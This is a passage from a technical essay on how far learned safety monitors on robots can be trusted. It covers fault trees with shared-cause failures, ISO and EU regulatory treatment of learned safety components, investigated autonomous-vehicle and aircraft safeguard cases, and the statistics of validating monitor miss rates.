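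The failure rates in the table describe hardware that breaks at random. Engineers call software errors systematic, because the same conditions always produce the same error, and they control these errors through careful development rather than by assigning them a rate. A learned monitor's misses are also systematic. The network can overlook a gloved hand while computing exactly what its weights specify, so self-tests such as memory checks and watchdogs do not detect this failure. A camera system could therefore be certified with a very low PFH and still miss every worker in white sleeves. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any fault.

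### A fault tree with a learned monitor

To build a fault tree, an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen together (an AND gate) and adds the probabilities of failures that are each enough on their own (an OR gate).

Suppose that once every 10 hours the policy commands a movement that would crush someone's hand, and that the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these movements. An accident requires both, so they meet at an AND gate:

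0.1 per hour × 0.01 = 0.001 per hour

That is one unprotected event every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks of continuous running. Performance level d allows at most one per million hours (114 years). To meet that limit, the monitor could miss only 1 in 100,000 such movements, or the policy could command one only every 10,000 hours.

Even a miss rate of 1 in 100 is generous by current standards. FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues, missed 8% of task failures and raised alarms on 35% of successes. Sun and colleagues trained a network to judge when a humanoid could stop safely, and it misclassified 5.9% of the unsafe states. Neither was built to detect hands, but their error rates show what good learned monitors achieve.

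Level d describes how often a safeguard breaks, while the fault tree gives how often a person goes unprotected, so the comparison between them needs qualifying. The two rates are nearly the same for a relay in frequent use. For a learned monitor, the number of unprotected events also depends on the policy. If a new version of the policy makes twice as many dangerous movements, the same monitor lets twice as many through. A manufacturer therefore cannot give a learned monitor a failure rate per hour that holds for every policy.

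### Shared causes

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the policy does. Suppose instead that 10% of the dangerous movements have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare on a camera that both use. The tree now has an OR gate with two branches:

- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 per hour
- Everything else: 0.1 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0009 per hour

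The total is 0.0109 per hour, or one unprotected event every 92 hours. Improving the monitor hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The table shows the time between unprotected events for different shares.

| Dangerous movements that defeat both | Monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
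| 0.1% | 910 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 1% | 500 hours | 910 hours |
| 10% | 92 hours | 99 hours |

If s is the share that defeats both and m is the monitor's miss rate on the rest, the monitor reduces risk by a factor of:

1 / [s + (1 − s) × m]

This can never exceed 1/s. With a 10% shared cause, even a monitor that catches everything else earns a factor of only 10.

The 10% is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured the true share for a learned policy and its monitor on a working robot. For duplicated hardware, engineers usually assume that between 1% and 10% of dangerous failures disable both channels. Learned systems could well be worse, because they have more in common:

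- **Cameras.** A dirty lens or low sun can hide a hand from the policy and the monitor at the same moment.
- **Training data.** If none of the recordings includes a worker in reflective sleeves, both networks may treat the sleeve as background.
- **Features.** SAFE and VLA-FAIL read the policy's own internal features. If the policy's image encoder has lost the difference between a glove and a folded cloth, a monitor that reads the encoder's output can't recover it.

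Comparing successive plans has the same problem, because a policy that has mistaken a hand for stock will probably keep planning the same grasp.

Building the two systems separately helps less than one might expect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. In a million test cases, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent, because the programmers had found the same cases difficult. Two networks trained by different teams may similarly perform poorly on the same dark or cluttered scenes.

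A different kind of sensor is a better remedy. A laser scanner measures distance with its own light, so low sun and unfamiliar sleeves affect it much less than they affect a camera, though a fault in the shared power supply could still disable both.

The way a team tests its monitor can hide a shared cause. If engineers stage dangerous movements by steering the arm at a dummy hand in good light, they measure a miss rate of m, which is 1% in the example. Testing on the policy's own dangerous movements would give 10.9%, because glare caused some of them. The miss rate in the fault tree should therefore come from situations where the policy itself went wrong.

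### What the standards require of learned components

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, sets out the safety functions that a robot and its work cell need and the performance level that each must achieve. Level d is typical for the important functions on a full-sized arm. The standard relies on ISO 13849-1 and related standards for the method of proving that performance.

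None of these standards bans neural networks, but their methods are hard to apply to one. Under ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, developers specify what the safety software must do, derive the design from that specification, and check each part against it. A network's weights come from training examples, so no reviewer can trace a given weight to a requirement. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. That entry doesn't quite cover a network that detects hands, but a certifier is unlikely to take it as support for using one.

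ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first, additional methods can make up for what those standards lack for the second, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A small network with a narrow task might fall into the second class, while a large vision-language-action model would probably fall into the third.

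The certifier Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* page explains that the report is guidance, so manufacturers cannot claim compliance with it as they could with a standard. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part again covers both AI within a safety function and conventional functions that protect a system using AI. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

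### Should a learned monitor get any credit?

The best argument for giving a learned monitor credit is that conventional sensors can't detect some hazards. A light curtain detects that something has crossed its beams but can't tell a hand from a carton, and no certified scanner recognizes that the gripper is holding a knife. If the monitor gets no credit, a robot that recognizes knives counts as no safer in the risk calculation than one that doesn't. The builder then has less reason to install the monitor, and may have to slow the robot down or fence it in.

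The credit given to a monitor matters less where a conventional safety channel already covers the hazard. Suppose a dangerous movement reaches a light curtain's stop circuit every 10 hours, and a learned monitor prevents nine out of ten of these, so that one reaches the circuit every 100 hours. If the circuit fails silently, the next dangerous movement will still probably reach it long before the next yearly test, so the monitor hardly changes the accident rate.

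A small credit might be enough for the hazards that only a learned monitor can detect. Under IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, engineers may credit an ordinary process controller not built to safety standards with at most a tenfold risk reduction, provided that it is independent of whatever caused the demand. They could treat a learned monitor similarly. However, by the shared-cause formula, even a tenfold reduction requires that less than 10% of failures defeat both the robot's policy and its monitor, and somebody would have to measure that share.

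The main objection is that the miss rate can change when the stock, lighting or policy changes, without any indication from the monitor. Conformal prediction doesn't help, because it limits false alarms rather than misses. Demonstrating a very low miss rate by testing also takes an impractical number of trials.

Crediting a monitor can also lead designers to remove other protection. A designer may use a monitor's credit for detecting people to justify a faster arm or a missing fence, and each miss then does more damage. On present evidence, a learned monitor shouldn't count towards level d. Crediting one with a tenfold risk reduction seems defensible for a hazard that no conventional sensor can detect, if the developer has measured how often the monitor misses the policy's own mistakes and repeats the measurement after each update.

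### Crediting only the conventional channel

The usual compromise is to credit a conventional safety channel with risk reduction and give the learned monitor no credit. The packing robot might have a certified laser scanner around its cell, a safety controller that limits the arm's speed, and a contactor that cuts the power. A learned monitor also watches the bins and can stop the arm earlier. This is the second arrangement in TR 5469, and the Simplex architecture applies the same idea to the choice of controller.

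An engineer can check whether the learned monitor has no credit by deleting it from the fault tree. If the robot no longer meets its target, the original calculation gave the monitor credit.

A convenience feature can unintentionally make a learned monitor part of the safety function. Suppose the scanner slows the arm whenever anything comes within two metres, and the line loses output because carts keep passing. Someone connects the learned camera so that the arm keeps its full speed when the camera identifies a cart. If the camera mistakes a crouching person for a cart, the arm doesn't slow down even though the scanner has detected the person. To stay outside the safety function, the monitor may only add stops or reduce speed, and must never cancel or weaken a conventional response. Synergistic Simplex deliberately breaks this rule when it lets learned lane detection soften the car's braking.

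Because some robots cannot stop safely at every moment, the engineer still has to include the monitor's unnecessary stops in the hazard analysis.

Certified channels have become more capable. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced an arm that moves at up to 10 m/s without a fence and has safety functions certified at performance level d, including detection of nearby objects. The company attributes the arm's abilities partly to "Physical AI" but doesn't specify whether the certified functions include any learned component. If they don't, the arm shows how much conventional sensing can achieve. But if a learned component was certified, other manufacturers would find an account of how the certifier, SGS Fimko, assessed it more useful than the arm.

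### Robots that need a learned policy to stop

The compromise works for an arm bolted to the floor because a contactor can stop it whatever the policy does. A two-legged robot such as the Unitree G1 in Ding and colleagues' work cell needs its balancing policy to carry out the stop. The safety function therefore includes a learned component even though every sensor and switch is conventional.

Even if the team's 12 successful test stops are representative of real stops, they support a risk reduction factor of only about 4.5 at 95% confidence, because the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Putting a certified light curtain in front of that policy can't make the whole function more reliable than its least reliable part.

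Existing standards also leave these robots out. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 (driverless industrial trucks) excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 (service robots) doesn't cover industrial sites. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

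The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade body A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the project was approved in May 2025 and that publication is planned for around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026, ISO was consulting on a committee draft, an early stage at which the requirements can still change substantially.

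The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover robots in homes or shops. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular jobs. Until at least 2028, the manufacturer of a humanoid has to argue from general standards how reliably the robot can stop, and customers have no common figure for comparing robots.

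### The European rules on self-evolving safety components

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Part A of its first annex lists the products that face the strictest assessment, including safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organization authorized by a member state, must assess these products. When the system is built into a robot, the body assesses only that system.

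Ordinary person detectors and safety controllers are in Part B. Their manufacturers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of an expert group on the regulation. A light curtain and a learned camera that do the same job could therefore need different assessments.

Much depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define. Almost every monitor in this field has fixed weights once it leaves the developer, so on a plain reading it isn't evolving. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues for a broader reading that includes pretrained networks with frozen weights, because their complex behaviour evolved during training. This stretches the word, and certifiers gain business from a broad reading. But a manufacturer that wrongly excludes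 frozen networks could sell a robot without a compulsory assessment, so it is safer to assume they are included until official guidance appears. The expert group's editors were still drafting the guide in April 2026.

The regulation also has technical requirements that affect learned monitors:

- The manufacturer fixes the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
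- A self-evolving machine that operates with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- If a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.

A monitor can meet the last requirement when its camera stops working, but not when its network fails to detect a hand, because then no component has failed in the ordinary sense and nothing triggers the stop.

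A second law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed how these rules relate to the EU's AI Act. Known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it took effect on 27 July 2026. It requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Without this change, a manufacturer might have faced separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus left the Part A entries on self-evolving components unchanged.

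EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until the Commission finishes. But delays in preparing those standards were one reason for the Omnibus. From January 2027, a notified body may therefore have to assess a learned safety component before the detailed AI requirements exist.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for automation or better performance don't qualify. A task monitor that ends hopeless grasps to save time therefore shouldn't qualify, but one that a manufacturer sells as protection against equipment damage might.

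These rules give manufacturers another reason to credit only the conventional channel, since a learned monitor that performs no safety function does not need assessment by a notified body. Leaving the monitor out of the fault tree may not exempt it from that assessment, though, because the Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A camera installed to keep the arm away from people arguably fits that definition even if it is given no credit.

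## What safeguards have done in deployed systems

Investigators have examined safeguards on self-driving cars and military aircraft in far more detail than those on robot arms. Designers of all three face the same tradeoff between safeguards that intervene too early and safeguards that intervene too late.

### Braking held back in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

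Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that didn't exist. They therefore restricted emergency braking:

- When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for a way round. The operator behind the wheel got no alert at this point.
- The system could not decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or increase its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second.
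- If braking within those limits couldn't prevent the collision, the car didn't brake hard at all. It sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

| Time before impact | Speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 44.7 mph | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and no predicted path crosses the car's |
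| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The system plans to steer round an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Steering round is no longer possible, and the one-second suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends, and the alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

Most of the delay in stopping came before the system recognized an emergency. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving steadily across the road. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

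Removing the one-second suppression alone would probably have changed little, although most accounts of this crash focus on it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. The table gives rough estimates of the car's speed at the point of impact if it had started braking at that distance, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
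|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Hardest braking within Uber's limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, but with deceleration building up four times as fast | 21 to 23 mph |
| All the braking that the road surface allowed, at once | stops just short |

Even the second row overstates the braking, because Uber's design ruled out hard braking when a collision could be softened but not avoided. The limits on braking force therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

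The Volvo's own emergency brake might have prevented the death, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving and relied on a person instead. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations with the factory brake active, which assumed perfect sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

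That person was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and few people could stay alert for a rare emergency after that many trips.

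The object classifier was almost certainly a learned component, as was usual by 2018. The suppression period and the braking limits were fixed rules.

Uber later removed the suppression, let deceleration build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It also kept each object's history when the classification changed, left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and put two people in each car. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms did not increase. However, by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, and a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance to stop, so this doesn't show that the original worry about false alarms was unfounded at the higher speed.

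### A harmful manoeuvre after a correct stop

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

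Here, pulling over itself did harm. The car had to know what it had hit before it could move safely, even though pulling over is usually a better response to a minor collision than blocking a lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering firm Exponent found errors in the detected location of the woman, the part of the car that struck her and the car's own position. The car then chose its response using this faulty information.

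The perception errors probably came at least partly from learned models, and the decision to pull over after a side impact was probably a written rule. A better rule would keep the car still after any unexplained contact until a person has checked. This would block some lanes unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than an unsafe pullover. Cruise moved in this direction in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

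A robot arm could fail in the same way if it returned to its home pose after a collision while someone's sleeve was caught in the gripper. A separate person detector, as in the earlier failure analysis, would guard against this.

The case also shows the risk of relying on an operator's first account. Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune. Anyone compiling statistics from that account would have recorded a successful emergency stop. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video showing the car dragging her, but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find evidence establishing an intent to deceive. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, partly over this omission, according to a Cruise statement republished by TipRanks.

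### Waymo's queue of confirmation requests

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests, and that the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

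*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

These stops were needless, at least where the car could have crossed safely without help. Waiting for confirmation causes little disruption when one car does it, but much more when many cars do it at once and queue for the same remote workers. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

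A warehouse could have the same problem if a wireless failure makes all its mobile robots stop in the aisles. Each robot would be in its own safe state, but together they could block the technician coming to help.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many stalled, so the figure doesn't give a failure rate. Waymo also doesn't say whether a learned confidence score or a written rule triggers a request, although its driving system relies heavily on learned models.

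Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". With fewer requests for human checks, a car that misjudges a junction is less likely to be corrected. But sending outage information is a better way to reduce false alarms than Uber's blanket delay, because it gives the car new evidence about why the signal is dark.

### An automatic pull-up for fighter aircraft

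The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, for example after fainting in a hard turn or while concentrating on a target.

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted trajectory with a profile of the terrain. If the two touch, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). It activates without pilot input, but the pilot can override it, according to Defense One's sponsored article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020).

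Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that pulled the aircraft up early would get in their way. Air Combat Command, which runs much of the Air Force's fighter fleet, lists the requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment at which pulling up would still avoid the ground.

For example, suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s. It loses 125 metres of height every second and would lose another 210 metres in a steady 5 g pull-up. If the aircraft needs one second to roll upright first, the system must act at about 335 metres, plus a margin for errors. A conscious pilot would normally start to pull up well before then. The backup controllers described earlier use the same principle.

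Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If those tests were representative of real emergencies, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be below 0.18% with 95% confidence. This is far stronger evidence than the 12 successful humanoid stops reported by Ding and colleagues. However, a real emergency may combine speed, attitude and terrain in a way that the test flights did not cover.

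By the latest count, automatic ground collision avoidance has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* attributes this count to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, gives the same numbers in *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, counted from late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older.

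Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is harder when the pilot was already starting to pull up than when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports the same disagreement. The manufacturer's stricter count is somewhat reassuring.

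The count also leaves out needless activations. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, according to Air Combat Command. If 600 aircraft each flew an assumed 200 hours a year for 11 years, the 12 saves would be one per 110,000 flight hours. At that rate, even one needless pull-up per 1,000 hours would mean 110 needless pull-ups for every save. Pilots might switch off a system that did this, so its strict limit on needless activations probably helps it save lives.

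Auto GCAS relies on the physics of flight and on stationary terrain, rather than a learned model, to determine when to act. Its success is therefore evidence for simple, well-tested backup controllers. Using a camera to recognize a hand among cartons is a much harder problem.

### Why these cases don't give failure rates

One well-investigated accident can reveal a design flaw and suggest how to fix it. The Cruise collision, for instance, is enough to show that a recovery manoeuvre needs its own safety check. It can't show how often such manoeuvres do harm, because nobody has published how many times Cruise's cars pulled over without incident.

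Even when the amount of driving is known, the accident rate can't be estimated precisely from a single accident. NTSB reports that Uber's test cars had covered the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. With one death in that distance, the true death rate could be anywhere from one per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million miles, at 95% confidence. The estimate is also biased upwards, because this route is singled out only because someone died on it, and including Uber's other routes would add miles but no deaths.

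Publicity also distorts the evidence. Journalists report a crash or a street full of stalled taxis, but rarely an emergency stop that works. Reports about Auto GCAS have the opposite bias, because its maker and the Air Force both publicize saves. Comparing its 12 saved aircraft with the one death involving Uber therefore can't show whether safeguards work better on aircraft than on cars.

### Records from learned robots at work

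Companies that deploy learned manipulators and humanoids mostly publish totals. In November 2025, Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reported on an 11-month deployment at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its robots loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. It reported more than 1,250 hours of operation, 90,000 parts loaded and 30,000 cars that the robots helped build.

Figure's targets were a cycle time of 84 seconds, more than 99% of parts placed correctly and no human interventions per shift. The company did not publish the number of interventions, so outsiders cannot calculate the mean time between interventions (MTBI).

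Each car needed three parts, so loading 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. At 84 seconds each, these would take 700 hours. The other 550 hours may have been spent waiting for the production line, running more slowly in the early months or recovering from mistakes. These explanations have very different implications for reliability, but the total hours are consistent with all of them.

At an average of 72 parts an hour, a robot loads 720 in a ten-hour shift, so it could meet the 99% accuracy target and still misplace about seven. To avoid interventions, the robot would have to correct all seven itself, or the welding line would have to tolerate them.

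Agility Robotics announced in the same month that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The commercial deployment had started about 17 months earlier, so the average was about 280 totes per working day. That is modest for an industrial machine, but the total doesn't show how many robots were working, for how many hours, or how often people intervened. Digit also works in an area separated from people, so even a perfect record there would not show that a learned monitor can protect someone standing next to the robot.

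Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, reported in November 2025 that a later model, π\*0.6, had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. The company also had the model assemble boxes for a real factory. If the 13-hour run had no interventions and the company set its length in advance, it rules out an MTBI below about 4.3 hours at 95% confidence. If the company picked its best run, the result shows only that such a run is possible.

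All three companies reported on their own robots, and "intervention" can mean different things. The *Habilis-β* test counted every timeout, but another company might count only the times when someone walked to the robot. Its figures would then leave out help from remote workers, such as correcting a grasp, however often they gave it.

### What an uptime figure leaves out

If a company reports 99% uptime over ten-hour shifts, its robot is down for six minutes per shift. That could be one six-minute repair or 36 ten-second resets, and the resets would require someone to respond about every 17 minutes.

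The denominator matters just as much. If a robot is scheduled for ten hours, spends two in planned maintenance and stops for half an hour, its uptime is 94% of the remaining eight hours but only 75% of the scheduled ten. A company can improve the first figure by reclassifying a breakdown as maintenance. It can also restrict the robot to easy objects or pause it before a difficult batch arrives, and readers can't tell from the percentage that it has done either.

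Uptime also doesn't show whether the robot's safeguards worked. A robot that never stops may have an excellent policy or a monitor that misses every failure. To tell which, an operator also needs the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. A per-item success rate doesn't show whether the safeguards worked either, because it counts a missed grasp and a crushed hand as one failure each.

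## The evidence needed before a safeguard is trusted

An operator has to test a safeguard directly, because uptime totals can't show whether it works. The test takes a lot of failures, and a good policy doesn't produce many.

### Five claims to prove

A safeguard needs evidence for five different claims. The table shows what goes wrong if only one of them is false.

| Claim | What happens if only this claim is false |
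|---|---|
| It detects failures | The gripper crushes a carton and there is no alarm |
| It rarely alarms without cause | The arm stops so often that staff switch the monitor off |
| It acts in time | The alarm comes as the carton hits the floor |
| Its intervention works | The arm retreats from the carton and hits a shelf |
| All of this holds in the place of use | The monitor passes its tests in the laboratory and misses black cartons in the warehouse |

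Small losses at each step add up. If a monitor detects 99% of failures, 95% of those alarms come in time, and 95% of the timely interventions work, the safeguard prevents only 89% of the harm. Guerin and colleagues recommend reporting the residual hazard, which covers all of these losses and is what an operator needs for a decision. Engineers also need separate records for detection, timing and intervention, because a better detector won't help much if the intervention is the weak point.

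### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a monitor catches every one of n failures in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so:

m ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all of 100 failures, the result supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 3%. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1% requires 299 failures without a miss (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1). FIPER's chair test had about seven failures, so it could at best have shown a miss rate below 35%.

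If the monitor misses one failure, the test needs 473 failures instead of 299 to support the same claim, and 628 if it misses two. The team has to set these numbers in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually pass a bad monitor. A good monitor can also easily fail the test. One that misses 0.5% of failures has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 without a miss, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance.

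Collecting 299 failures takes about 2,200 attempts if 13.7% of attempts fail, as in the RESCUE simulations, and about 30,000 if 1% fail. At the 124 tasks an hour that Tommoro Robotics reported for its packing robot, this would take about 18 hours in the first case and 240 in the second. A monitor is therefore harder to validate when the robot's policy fails less often. False alarms are much easier to measure because successful attempts are plentiful.

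The same reasoning works for rates per hour. If harmful events occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), and setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/t. Performance level d requires a rate below one per million hours, and showing this would take about 3 million hours without an event. That is 342 years for one robot, or about three and a half years for a hundred robots running day and night with no software changes.

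### Repeated attempts on the same task

The bound assumes that each failure is an independent test of the monitor. If an operator records ten failures on the same badly stacked bin, they are not independent, because a monitor that detects the first will probably detect the other nine.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth:

effective n = n / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

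Here k is the number of failures from each scene, and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same scene. If 300 failures come from 30 scenes and ρ is 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as 55 independent failures, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If the monitor always catches or always misses the failures in a given scene, ρ is 1 and the 300 failures provide only as much evidence as 30. ρ can't be estimated from a test without any misses, because there are no misses to correlate.

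*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, deals with clustering by resampling whole tasks. To calculate each confidence interval, it draws 76 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the cases from each task together, and repeats this 5,000 times. This would work for robots too, except after a test with no misses, because every resample would also have none. It is safer to count one failure per scene.

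Counting every check a monitor makes would be far worse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use individual checks as their unit and acknowledge that treating them as independent is approximate at best. Their worked example has a log of 50,000 checks. A monitor that checks ten times a second would fill such a log in 83 minutes, during which the lighting and the kind of stock might not change.

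### Where the failures come from

In fault injection, engineers cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for them. They pull a carton out of the gripper, cover a camera or cut the network link. A team could stage 300 failures in a few days and test a stop at the worst moment as often as it liked. This makes fault injection the best source of evidence about timing and interventions.

Staged failures are weaker evidence about detection, because engineers stage only the failures they can think of. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) requires test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, and a reliable way to judge each result. Suppose that 4% of an arm's real failures are jams and its monitor misses half of them. The true miss rate is then at least 2%, but a test in which the monitor catches all 299 dropped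 cartons and faces no jams would seem to show that the rate is below 1%.

Simulation can produce thousands of the policy's own failures and repeat each one with and without the safeguard, as in the branching experiments described earlier. But the results may not hold on a real robot. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested stayed within its limit in every simulated run but crossed it repeatedly on a real track. Simulation is therefore useful for finding faults in a safeguard, but it is a poor basis for a final estimate of the miss rate.

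In silent running, the monitor operates on the real robot and records its alarms, but nothing acts on them. This solves a problem that Salako and Muhammad describe. When a monitor intervenes, a safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In silent running, every attempt plays out, so the log gives the true rates of misses and false alarms, as well as the time between an alarm and any damage that followed.

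Silent running can't show whether the intervention works. It is also unacceptable for a monitor that is the only protection against injury, because the test would let the injuries happen. The certified safety channel has to stay active throughout, and the outcome of any attempt it stops early is unknown.

In supervised operation, the monitor acts and a person watches. This is the first test of the whole loop, including how staff react to alarms, on the policy's own failures. The supervisor may weaken the test by stepping in before the monitor would have, or by not paying attention, as happened in Tempe. For a task monitor, the operator can keep the evidence unbiased by choosing one attempt in ten at random beforehand and running the monitor silently on it, although this forgoes a tenth of the monitor's benefit.

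Operators still need all of this evidence when interventions are becoming rarer. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the equivalent trend for self-driving cars, in which human drivers take over less and less often, and find it useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

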